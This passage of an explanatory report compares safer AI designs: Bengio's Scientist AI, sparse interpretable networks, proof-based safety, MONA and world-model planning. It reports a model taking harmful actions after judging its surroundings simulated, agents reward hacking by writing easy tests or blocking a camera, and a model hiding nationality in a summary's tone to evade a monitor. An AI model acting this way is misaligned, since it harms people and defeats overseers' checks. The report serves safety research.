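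The competing view is that developers can correct the behaviour by choosing better training tasks. Anthropic's investigation provides some of the best evidence for it. In the company's simulation of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. Biased reasoning has also generally declined across Anthropic's released models. When the company added more alignment tasks to RL, biased reasoning fell further on a test kept out of training. We would not expect that improvement if RL inevitably made models worse.

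Anthropic also looked for the cause in its training records but did not find a definite root cause. It found examples of biased reasoning in RL, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the tasks were not directly rewarding it. This is harder to reconcile with a simple version of Bengio's argument. But the check covered biased reasoning, not recklessness, and thousands of tasks that each reward persistence could together teach a model to persist regardless of the consequences, even if no single task would.

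The improvement in the simulated test is also hard to interpret. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and they were right. They might be more careful on real systems, or they might persuade themselves that those are simulated too, as Mythos 5 did. Thirty percent is a high rate for an action that could seriously harm someone. Mythos 5 did worse than other Claude models on several related tests, so part of the improvement since then may be a return to normal.

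The blackmail that Kutasov and colleagues studied complicates both positions. It appears to come from pretraining, which fits the part of Bengio's argument about imitation and suggests that replacing only the RL stage would leave some of the problem in place. But better training data greatly reduced the blackmail without any change to the basic training method.

The two sides differ mostly about what will happen with stronger models. Anthropic's remedies worked on failures it had already seen and could reproduce, but its testers had never tried the combination of circumstances that led to these incidents. If new kinds of failure appear faster than developers can find and train against them, Bengio could be right about the trend even though each fix works. Anthropic does not claim to be finding and fixing failures faster than they appear. It calls alignment an unsettled science and supports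 a coordinated slowdown in frontier development to give safety research time to catch up.

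## Scientist AI: a proposed replacement for training by reinforcement learning

Yoshua Bengio thinks the failures of 2026 follow from the way developers train agents, so he wants to replace that training. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in June 2025, is designing a system called Scientist AI. Its core is a neural network that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. The network's training takes no account of what people do with the estimates. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and proves a theorem about its safety. There are no known published experiments with a trained version.

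Scientist AI relies on the difference between predicting what agents do and being an agent. A weather model forecasts storms without preferring them to sunshine. Bengio hopes that a network could forecast what a fraudster will say, and who will lose money, without choosing its own answers based on the effects they would have. LawZero's design marks the data, trains the predictor on it, and then controls which answers the system releases.

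### Marking who said what

The first stage turns raw text into statements that are either true or false. Most are communication acts, which are records that a source said something, with details such as the date. For example, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is one or the other. Similarly, a false claim on a Flat Earth Society page becomes a true record that the society made that claim in 2025.

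The other form, factual syntax, covers direct measurements, program outputs, and proven theorems. The system also uses it for hypotheses, which are statements about the world whose probability the network must estimate. Ordinary text stays in the first form by default.

Bengio and colleagues set requirements for this step but give no finished algorithm. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that engineers could decide which sources count as factual, so nobody would have to check individual statements. For example, a database of machine-checked proofs could count, while a news site would not. He expects a small percentage of errors to matter little, because the verified facts mainly teach the network what a factual statement looks like. People could then use the same form to ask about politics or psychology.

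It is uncertain how well this would carry over, because the data would contain very few verified facts in those fields. Bengio and colleagues treat it as an assumption to test in experiments, for instance with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask what is true or what someone said.

### One claim, two models

Suppose 100 web pages about a food supplement called Zeltin contain the words "Zeltin prevents". The next word is "colds" on 90 of them, because shops have copied the maker's leaflet, and the other ten name other illnesses. A language model with no other information gets the lowest pretraining loss by giving "colds" a probability of 0.9, whether or not the claim is true. RLHF may later make the model's answer more careful, but the reward depends on which answers people prefer.

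The predictor would instead have a record that the maker's leaflet stated "Zeltin prevents colds", and it would have to estimate the probability of the claim itself. Say this starts at 0.2. The maker would probably print the claim in any case, with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. The new probability is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.22.

The 90 copies add no evidence, because shops would copy the leaflet whether or not Zeltin works. Suppose the data also include measurements from a trial in which people who took Zeltin had as many colds as people who did not. If this result has a probability of 0.1 when Zeltin works and 0.9 when it doesn't, the probability that Zeltin works falls to about 0.03. The predictor can still give a high probability that a shop's page will recommend Zeltin, because what the page will say is a separate question from whether Zeltin works.

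The contrast is less sharp with real language models. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that these models rarely endorse conspiracy theories, even those that are common online. Bengio accepted this, and gave widely shared social biases as a better example of falsehoods that language models repeat. Both men think today's models probably represent what is true somewhere inside, because it helps with prediction. But Bengio objects that such a model answers a question as some kind of person would, and users can't tell how closely the answer matches what the model represents as true.

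### Approximating a Bayesian posterior

The Zeltin calculation uses Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of a hypothesis if it predicted the evidence better than its rivals did. Scientist AI is supposed to do this for every statement together. It starts from a prior *P₀*, which assigns a probability to each possible account of how the world works and favours accounts with short descriptions. If *D* is the marked dataset, *x* is what a question takes as given and *y* is the statement in question, the ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior,

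*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P₀*(*y* | *x*, *D*).

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly except in toy problems, so a neural network *Q* approximates it. Training lowers a loss that reaches zero only when *Q* matches the posterior on every question. Bengio and colleagues require a loss with this property but do not specify its exact formula.

A second trained component, the Explainer, suggests unobserved statements that might help with a question, such as "the maker paid for the trial". The predictor estimates a probability for each one, and the system averages over several such sets of statements. Whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the claim itself among its suggestions. This trains the network to judge facts even in fields where the data contain only what people have said.

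These statements play much the same role as a reasoning model's chain of thought, except that each is a separate claim with its own probability, and training penalises probabilities that contradict one another. People could read the statements to see why the system gave its answer.

In the paper, an answer is "honest" if it depends on the prior, the data and the network, and not on the effects the answer would have. An honest predictor can still be wrong, for example if the data are poor or the network has had too little training.

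### Withholding risky answers

In the third stage, ordinary computer code called a scaffold passes questions to the predictor and controls which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It converts each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α.

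If an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.003, the log-odds rise by 1.10. With α set to 1, the scaffold withholds the answer. An answer that raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.20 increases the log-odds by only 0.81, so the scaffold releases it, even though it adds fifty times as much risk in absolute terms. People therefore have to choose α for the particular harm, and Bengio regards this as a decision for society. The comparison also assumes that silence is safe, which is not always true in medicine, for example.

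Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If voters trust the system, a forecast that one candidate will win might cause that candidate to win, and the opposite forecast might be just as accurate. A predictor free to pick either forecast would therefore determine the election result. The design avoids this by asking the predictor for the probability of a win *given that* the system publishes a certain forecast, a question with only one answer. If several forecasts would each prove accurate, the scaffold selects one using written rules that people can audit.

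### Consequence invariance

Bengio once showed a meeting of RL researchers a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil". He objects to training a system to achieve something in the world. A condition called consequence invariance is meant to prevent this. Under it, nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers would cause. Training may compare those answers only with what the fixed dataset implies.

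The formal definition uses symmetry. For example, a number might go up or down by one at each step, with the system's published forecasts influencing which way it goes, and the prior might treat the two directions alike. Swapping up and down in every possible future, while leaving the past as it was, turns each predictor into its mirror image. A training objective is consequence-invariant if it gives a predictor and its mirror image the same loss, for every swap of this kind that keeps the past and the prior unchanged. An objective that favours predictors whose forecasts push the number up would fail this test, because it would give a higher loss to their mirror images, which push the number down. Bengio and colleagues proved that the exact posterior satisfies the corresponding condition for predictors.

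The protection is limited by the available symmetries. In the same example, the swap leaves zero unchanged, so the condition does not rule out a predictor that steers the number towards zero.

The system is still allowed to predict consequences, and the guardrail depends on these predictions. If the system's answers later have visible effects, developers may add those effects to the data for a new training run as ordinary observations, but may not use them to choose between versions of the system. Taken literally, this would stop a company from releasing two versions and keeping the one customers liked better, which is a normal way to improve a product. RLHF also breaks the condition, because its reward depends on how an answer affects the person who reads it.

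### The theorem

The theorem concerns one specified harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a chosen limit over the whole period of use. Training might produce such a predictor by chance.

The proof sorts all possible predictors into bands with nearly equal loss. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. Let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then, at every step of training,

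probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This is because the dangerous share in each band is at most *C* × *R*, so the average over all bands can't be larger.

The bound is useful only if *C* × *R* is far below 1, and nobody can compute either number in practice. The theorem requires only that *C* be finite. If *C* were a billion in the example, the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies anyway. The argument for safety therefore depends on the assumptions behind the theorem:

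| Assumption | What could break it |
|---|---|
| Training contains no signal about consequences | A developer keeps the version whose effects it likes best |
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | One common blind spot hides many harms |
| Training does not make them much more common by accident | Dangerous predictors share some feature that training favours |
| The prior and the data are neutral | Someone plants data in order to steer the answers |
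| Even the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | The data contain too little about a hazard, or many small risks add up |

The theorem does not cover misuse of an honest predictor, harm from isolated mistakes, questions designed to trick the system, interactions between several predictors, or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, calls the work a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

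Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler result for readers who doubt that *C* is small. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, so if the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, the predictor will eventually be safe too. But every developer must stop training early, and the result does not guarantee that the predictor will be safe by then.

### What a developer would keep and change

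Unlike capsule networks, Scientist AI would change few parts of the existing technology, which is an advantage for a challenger to RL-trained agents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it would use the same kinds of neural network (including transformers), the same gradient-based training and the same raw text. Only the objective and how the data is processed would differ. The predictor should therefore run on existing chips, and it could benefit from most improvements that other developers make to architecture or memory.

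Switching to Scientist AI would still cost a developer more than adopting RLHF did, because RLHF added little to the cost of an existing model. The guarantees for Scientist AI require training from scratch, because an ordinary pretrained model has already learned to imitate people. A developer could instead fine-tune such a model with the new objective and data, but would lose the guarantees. Image developers accepted training from scratch when they moved to diffusion, but they could see that it produced better pictures.

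The amount of computation Scientist AI needs depends on how developers use it. If they kept their present agent and added a separate predictor to monitor it, Wiblin estimated that they would need about twice the computation, since they would build two models of similar ability. Bengio called this roughly right, but thought a guardrail might need less because predicting harm is a narrower task. He noted that using a second full-size language model as a monitor also doubles the computation. If Scientist AI replaced the agent, he expected training to take about as much computation as it does now.

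Scientist AI could be slower to answer questions. Before releasing an answer, it has to estimate the answer, the risk of releasing it and the risk of withholding it. If the Explainer generated ten sets of five statements for each of these three estimates, and the predictor evaluated every statement plus one conclusion per set, one answer would take 3 × 10 × 6 = 180 evaluations. That may be acceptable, since reasoning models already generate thousands of tokens before they answer, but a system monitoring a busy agent would have to repeat these evaluations for every risky action.

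The design's alignment tax, meaning how much usefulness it gives up for safety, is unknown. LawZero says there is no trade-off because accuracy and safety support each other. That may be true of the predictor's estimates, but the guardrail makes the system less useful whenever it withholds a good answer. The predictor might also have too little information to answer many practical questions confidently. Bengio prefers an admission of uncertainty to false confidence in a safety check, but customers who want a task done may not share that preference.

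### The plan and the money

Bengio described a plan in stages, beginning with LawZero publishing its method for marking data. LawZero would then train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with open-weight models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also fine-tune a larger pretrained model, preferably one that had not yet gone through RL, and check whether measures of deception fell during fine-tuning. Scientist AI would first be used as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other companies' agents. Complete agents built on the same principles would come last, perhaps years later.

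Success is hard to measure. Bengio said LawZero's experiments had already shown that most open-weight models do worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had tuned them to the tests. A lower score would therefore not show that the new objective had made a model less capable. Results from small models might also fail to hold for large ones, as the comparison of LSTMs with transformers showed.

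LawZero's *Research* page describes no test of a Scientist AI predictor, though it does describe an experiment on whether language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. The page is incomplete, since it omits the 2026 safety paper, but that paper proposes experiments and reports none. So far the case for Scientist AI is theoretical, whereas the paper that introduced the transformer reported translation scores that other groups could check.

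LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists by the time of the interview, before the paper came out. It announced in July 2026 that Nvidia had donated computing resources (LawZero, 2026), and in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will help set up a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026, gives 2027 as the target for the first working products.

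The two governments are somewhat like the sponsor that Liebowitz and Margolis describe. Their money should be enough for a proof of concept. But Bengio estimates that a full-scale model trained from scratch would cost billions, and he hopes good early results would persuade companies, governments or philanthropists to pay for it. He agreed with Wiblin that the first customers might be in fields such as banking, where an unreliable agent can do expensive damage.

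A guardrail is the easiest version to adopt, because a company can add it without changing its own model, but it has the least protection from the theorem. A guardrail made by fine-tuning would not have the guarantees, and it would have to judge an agent that someone else had trained. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent that learns specifically to defeat a guardrail will always find a way, because no neural network is free of errors.

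A guardrail could still help without a guarantee. Companies now often monitor one language model with another, or even with a copy of the same model, and the two may share faults. Anthropic's investigation of the 2026 incidents found that copies of Mythos 5 that were not carrying out the attack were better at recognising a real target than the copies that were, which gives some support for using a separate judge.

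### Whether a strong predictor becomes an agent

An old objection to building a pure predictor, or "oracle", is that accuracy can itself become a goal. A system rewarded for good forecasts over many years might lie today to obtain more computing power, or try to make the world easier to predict, in the extreme case by getting everyone killed.

Bengio replies that such a plan could improve the AI's score only if training rewarded future accuracy. Scientist AI trains on a fixed set of past data, so nothing it causes later can improve its score in that training run. This answers the original objection well, and it explains why the ban on selecting versions by their effects must be so strict.

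A harder version of the objection is that the network might develop a goal-seeking process by accident. It could then answer nearly every question accurately, and its developers could miss the few false answers that serve a hidden aim. Bengio and colleagues reply that the hidden aim would either show up in the Explainer's statements or move the answers away from the posterior, and that training penalises such deviations. They concede that the network might contain information that the Explainer never puts into words.

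The penalty could also be very small. Suppose training gives equal weight to a billion questions, and a dangerous predictor answers 10,000 of them wrongly. That is 0.001 percent of the questions, so its average loss barely changes. The design gives extra weight to questions about harm, which helps, but Bengio and colleagues accept that localised errors can leave a predictor in the same loss band. Their argument then depends on such predictors being rare.

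People could also turn an honest predictor into an agent on purpose. A short program could ask it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, and repeat. Bengio accepts that someone could remove the guardrail and do this, and he looks to international agreements rather than the design to prevent it.

### Whether dangerous predictors are really rare

The main argument that harmful predictors would be rare is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 damaging messages to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

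This estimate is only meant to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. But the estimate is so small almost entirely because it treats them as independent. If one predictor in 1,000 overlooks a certain kind of emotional manipulation wherever it occurs, that predictor makes all the errors together, and the share is 10⁻³. Neural networks often have blind spots like this because they apply what they learn from one case to similar cases. The paper counts this kind of systematic error as dangerous, and warns that its estimate of rarity could fail if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalises. Since *R* is the largest share in any band, a large share in one band is enough to spoil the simple bound.

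In the interview, Bengio described the guarantee in more reassuring terms. He said it protects against anything a randomly initialised network could do only by incredible luck, and that such a network can't do much harm. But the theorem compares the trained predictor with random networks that have the same loss. Hardly any random networks predict well, and one that did would be very capable. So the harmlessness of ordinary random networks is weak evidence that the ones that predict well are harmless. Bengio and colleagues recognise in the paper that they need this stronger claim, and they support it with informal arguments about geometry in very high dimensions.

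Experiments could more easily refute the claim than confirm it. Researchers could train many predictors to a similar loss and search hard for dangerous ones. If they found many, *R* or *C* would have to be large. If they tested 1,000 independently trained predictors and found none, they could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are dangerous. That would be useful, but it would fall far short of showing that the chance is astronomically small.

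### Whether it can match agents that learn by practice

RL-trained agents get much of their skill from practice. Wiblin recalled that earlier language models knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page, and that fixing this took a lot of extra training. A predictor trained only on fixed data might have the same weakness.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. It would learn how likely each action is to achieve a goal, and the scaffold could use those probabilities to choose an action. He compared this with model-based RL, in which a system learns how its environment works and uses that knowledge to plan.

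This seems workable for tasks that existing agents have attempted many times, but it makes Scientist AI dependent on records from the agents it is meant to replace. Scientist AI would also be slower to correct its mistakes. An RL-trained agent that makes a new kind of mistake can try again and learn from the result within the same training run, whereas LawZero would have to add the result to the dataset and retrain or fine-tune the predictor. Bengio expects that research on continual learning, which aims to let models absorb new information as they go, will reduce this delay.

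The system could still run experiments through the scaffold. Suppose two theories are equally likely. An experiment that would give the same result under both provides no information, while one that is certain to give different results provides one bit, enough to settle the question. A good predictor can estimate in advance how much information an experiment would provide, and the scaffold can choose informative experiments that pass the guardrail's safety check. But the rules forbid training the predictor on the effects of its own choices.

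Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current models given the same data and computation, because it would learn causes, which stay the same when circumstances change. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably be investing in the approach if that were true. Bengio answered that the companies had not yet seen the mathematics and were too busy competing to consider a different approach. Both explanations for the lack of investment are plausible, and a direct comparison of small models would provide the first real evidence.

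### Whether agents built on it keep the guarantee

Developers mostly want agents, but the theorem does not cover them. Bengio and colleagues place the safety of agents built on the predictor outside the 2026 paper's scope. In the interview, Bengio said that he could extend the same mathematics to agents, and LawZero is working on this.

An agent searches for actions that score well, and this search can find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail approves one in 10,000 harmful actions. If the agent proposed only one harmful action, the guardrail would almost certainly block it. But if the agent's planning process tried 50,000 different harmful actions, and the guardrail's mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be over 99 percent.

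Bengio's solution is to use the same network for both jobs and to control how it learns them. The predictor would also estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and training would keep the agent away from actions where the guardrail's uncertainty is high. This should remove any incentive a separately trained agent might have to look for loopholes. It would work less well where the guardrail is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low.

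Small risks can also accumulate over a long task. Suppose each of an agent's actions adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster, far below a threshold of 1, and the agent takes 1,000 actions. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A one-in-a-million risk becomes about 2 percent, even though the guardrail approved every action. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk allowance among the actions and leave the details to future work. With an allowance of 1 for the whole task, each of the 1,000 actions could add only 0.001 on average, so the guardrail would have to detect very small changes in risk or block many harmless actions.

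## Four other safer designs and what they cost

LawZero hopes to make AI safer by changing the training objective. Other groups have proposed making a network's connections readable, requiring a proof before a system may act, rewarding agents one step at a time, or having machines plan with a learned model of the world. The only well-measured drawback is that one kind of readable network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one. None of these four designs has replaced RL-trained agents at a leading developer.

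### Networks that people can read

A single neuron in an ordinary transformer usually takes part in many unrelated jobs, so looking at it reveals little about how the network works. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this by setting most of the weights to zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. After each training step, the software keeps only the largest weights in each matrix, and the share it keeps gradually shrinks until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remains. The OpenAI group hopes researchers could eventually use such networks to examine how a model deceives people or pursues goals, instead of relying on its behaviour alone.

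The group trained small models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each choice, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss at a fixed level. The remaining part is called a circuit. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary, or dense, models with a similar pretraining loss.

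The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another registers which kind it was. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal. When the group removed only a task's circuit, performance collapsed, which is good evidence that the model relies on that circuit.

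The group used another circuit to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. If two brackets each give a signal of 1, the average is 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200. The group therefore expected the model to close too few brackets at the end of a long nested list, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so studying a readable network can sometimes reveal a fault in dense ones.

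Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense models, both to train and to run. Brumby's makers estimate that training an ordinary 14-billion-weight model costs about $200,000. If the same multiple applied at that size, a sparse equivalent would cost $20 million to $200 million to train.

GPUs are part of the reason. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on everything else, including the scattered weights of a sparse model. Gao and colleagues argue that even a special chip could not close the gap, because it would need extra wiring to carry each weight to the right place, which would leave less room for arithmetic. If they are right, the hardware lottery is not the whole explanation. They think sparse models will probably never match the best dense ones.

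They suggest using sparse networks to study dense models instead of replacing them. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal activity into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one and carried the change across a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

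*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the surviving weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. But these networks are small. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and behaviour such as deception may not have a circuit simple enough for a person to follow.

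*Steerling-8B* (2026), from the company Guide Labs, introduced a language model that can trace each token it writes to the prompt, to concepts that people understand, and to its training data. The company trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports performance within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. That suggests the design sacrifices little performance, but the other models differ from Steerling in many ways. A direct measurement would compare Steerling with an ordinary model trained on the same data with the same amount of computation.

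Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that capability and interpretability both improved as training computation increased a thousandfold. This is encouraging, though an interpretable model could improve with scale and still be less capable than an ordinary one.

To make the model safer, a developer finds the concepts behind a harmful answer and suppresses them, without retraining. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) demonstrates this on a prompt that had led the model to give instructions for explosives. A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that the company apparently trains the model to match labelled concepts, so the labels could look right without affecting the model's decisions. The demonstration partly answers this objection, because suppressing a concept that had no effect would change nothing, but the model could still pass harmful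 information through concepts with harmless-sounding labels.

### Requiring a proof

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A system would need a quantitative guarantee of safety based on three components. A world model describes how the system's actions could affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines what must not happen, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification under the world model.

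Suppose a neural network controls a pump that fills a tank, and the specification is that the tank must never hold more than 60 litres. In the world model, between 1 and 3 litres drain away each minute. The verifier confirms that the network never adds more than 3 litres a minute, and adds none once the tank holds 50. If the tank holds less than 50 litres, it will hold less than 50 + 3 − 1 = 52 a minute later. If it holds between 50 and 60, it will hold at most 59. A tank that starts below the limit therefore stays below it, however the developer trained the network. But if rain can also get in and the world model leaves it out, the real tank can exceed 60 litres even though the proof is correct.

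The British research agency ARIA started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to put this approach into practice, and now backs it with £59 million. ARIA hoped to demonstrate "gatekeepers", systems that let a powerful AI act only within proven limits, and to build agreement that such AI should always have one. It set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop the necessary machine learning.

ARIA cancelled that part in November 2025. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the required abilities. He had also expected to reject every team that applied for the money. Nora Ammann, who later succeeded him as director, adds in the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers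 had become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and will end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. The programme therefore no longer aims to develop its own AI system with guarantees, and mostly uses other developers' agents to write proofs about software.

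Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) explains why it would matter if proofs took less work. Engineers spent about 27 person-years verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, which is fewer than 350 lines per person per year. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose AI models produced verified code for 82 percent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third. AI has also translated the compression library zlib into the proof language Lean, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

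Ammann concedes that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, which is a serious limitation for a general agent. A programmer can define what it means to restore a compressed file, but nobody has a comparable definition of giving harmless advice, or a model of everything an agent might affect on the internet. ARIA's answer is to start with systems that people can specify precisely, build tools for finding hidden assumptions, and monitor whether the real world still matches the model. This seems reasonable for firewalls and power grids, but it leaves general agents for later.

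The tools could also help developers who keep using RL. Dalrymple pointed out that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of software tests, because a proof must cover every case. Developers could use the checker to reward agents during training, although an agent could still exploit a bad specification.

Other researchers are still looking for broader guarantees. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a new non-profit whose founders include the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. They hope to repeat what happened in cryptography, where precise definitions of security replaced a cycle of breaking and patching codes. RESI expects developers to adopt a design that provides more assurance without making a model less useful, because safety concerns already delay some releases.

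### Rewarding each step by its prospects

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep RL but change how it assigns credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method, from Google DeepMind, targets reward hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a check first and exploiting its absence later. At step *t*, ordinary RL favours actions that raise the total reward from then on,

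*rₜ* + *rₜ₊₁* + … + *r_T*,

where *T* is the last step. MONA favours actions that raise

*rₜ* + *approvalₜ*.

Here *approvalₜ* is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model, but must judge the action without seeing its outcome. An agent can still learn a long plan if the overseer understands why each step helps, but the agent gains nothing from preparing a trick that the overseer would not recognise as useful.

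The group tested this in three environments. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests, even overly simple ones, and for code that passed them. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9 for correctness, and the code then earns 1.0 on the easy tests or 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary RL rewards the test-writing step for the total, which is 1.9 with easy tests and 1.5 with thorough ones, so it teaches the model to write easy tests. MONA rewards that step only for correctness, which is 0.9 either way, so it doesn't favor easy tests. In the experiment, ordinary RL produced higher measured rewards, but MONA's programs did better on thorough tests that the model had not seen.

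In the second environment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. In the data the group built, nationality always predicted the right answer, and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. Ordinary RL trained the model to encode the nationality in the summary's tone. The model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. With MONA, the model made about the best decisions possible without using nationality.

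The third was a simple grid in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected the box falling in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score by pushing both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the data released with the original work that after ordinary RL training, the agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9 percent of the time.

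A perfect overseer is easy to supply in a toy world. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a trained model. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have needed more training. If a real agent takes 40 commands to fix a bug, the developer would also need 40 good judgements, one for each command, while ordinary RL needs only one run of the software tests.

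The overseer also has to judge a step by whether it seems sensible, not by its result. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a fixed copy of the model would finish the loan task, the trained model again hid the nationality in its summary. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that detects the tests and prints the expected answers.

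The main objection is that MONA gives up some of what makes RL valuable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback, but reply that Go's score measures success perfectly, whereas a surprising success on a badly measured task may be a cheat. Developers can also let the agent optimise over a few steps before the overseer's judgement takes over. In the grid world, this made the agent better at the task when the overseer was unreliable, but the agent cheated again when it optimised over enough steps.

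Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of early 2025, because those systems posed limited risks and developers could still detect and correct most cheating. That advice looks weaker after the failures of 2026, but nobody has shown that multi-step reward hacking caused those failures. There is no known trial of MONA on a leading agent, so its alignment tax at that scale is unknown.

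### Planning with a learned model of the world

Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, wants to replace much more of the current paradigm. He left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. Fortune (2025) describes its goal as AI that understands physics, has lasting memory and plans complex actions, instead of just predicting the next word.

Patience (2026), in *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round*, reports that AMI is building on LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network turns an observation, such as a video frame, into a compact vector *sₜ*. Another predicts the next vector from this one and a possible action *aₜ*:

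*ŝₜ₊₁* = *P*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*).

Predicting the vector instead of every pixel lets the system ignore details it can't predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. To act, it predicts the results of many sequences of actions and chooses the sequence with the lowest score. The score combines the distance between the predicted result and the goal with penalties for breaking safety rules.

Suppose a robot arm considers two ways to pick up a cup. The faster one has a penalty of 1, but the world model predicts that the arm would hit a person's hand, which adds 100. The slower one has a penalty of 3, so the robot chooses it. LeCun has long argued that such a machine would be easier to control than a language model, because people write its goals and limits explicitly and can change them without retraining the network. AMI also promotes the design as more capable for factories, robots and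 healthcare. Sacra's company profile *AMI Labs* lists safe control among the company's aims.

The approach has some experimental support. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories where it had not trained. This shows the method can work on short physical tasks, but not that it can match RL-trained agents at writing software or doing research.

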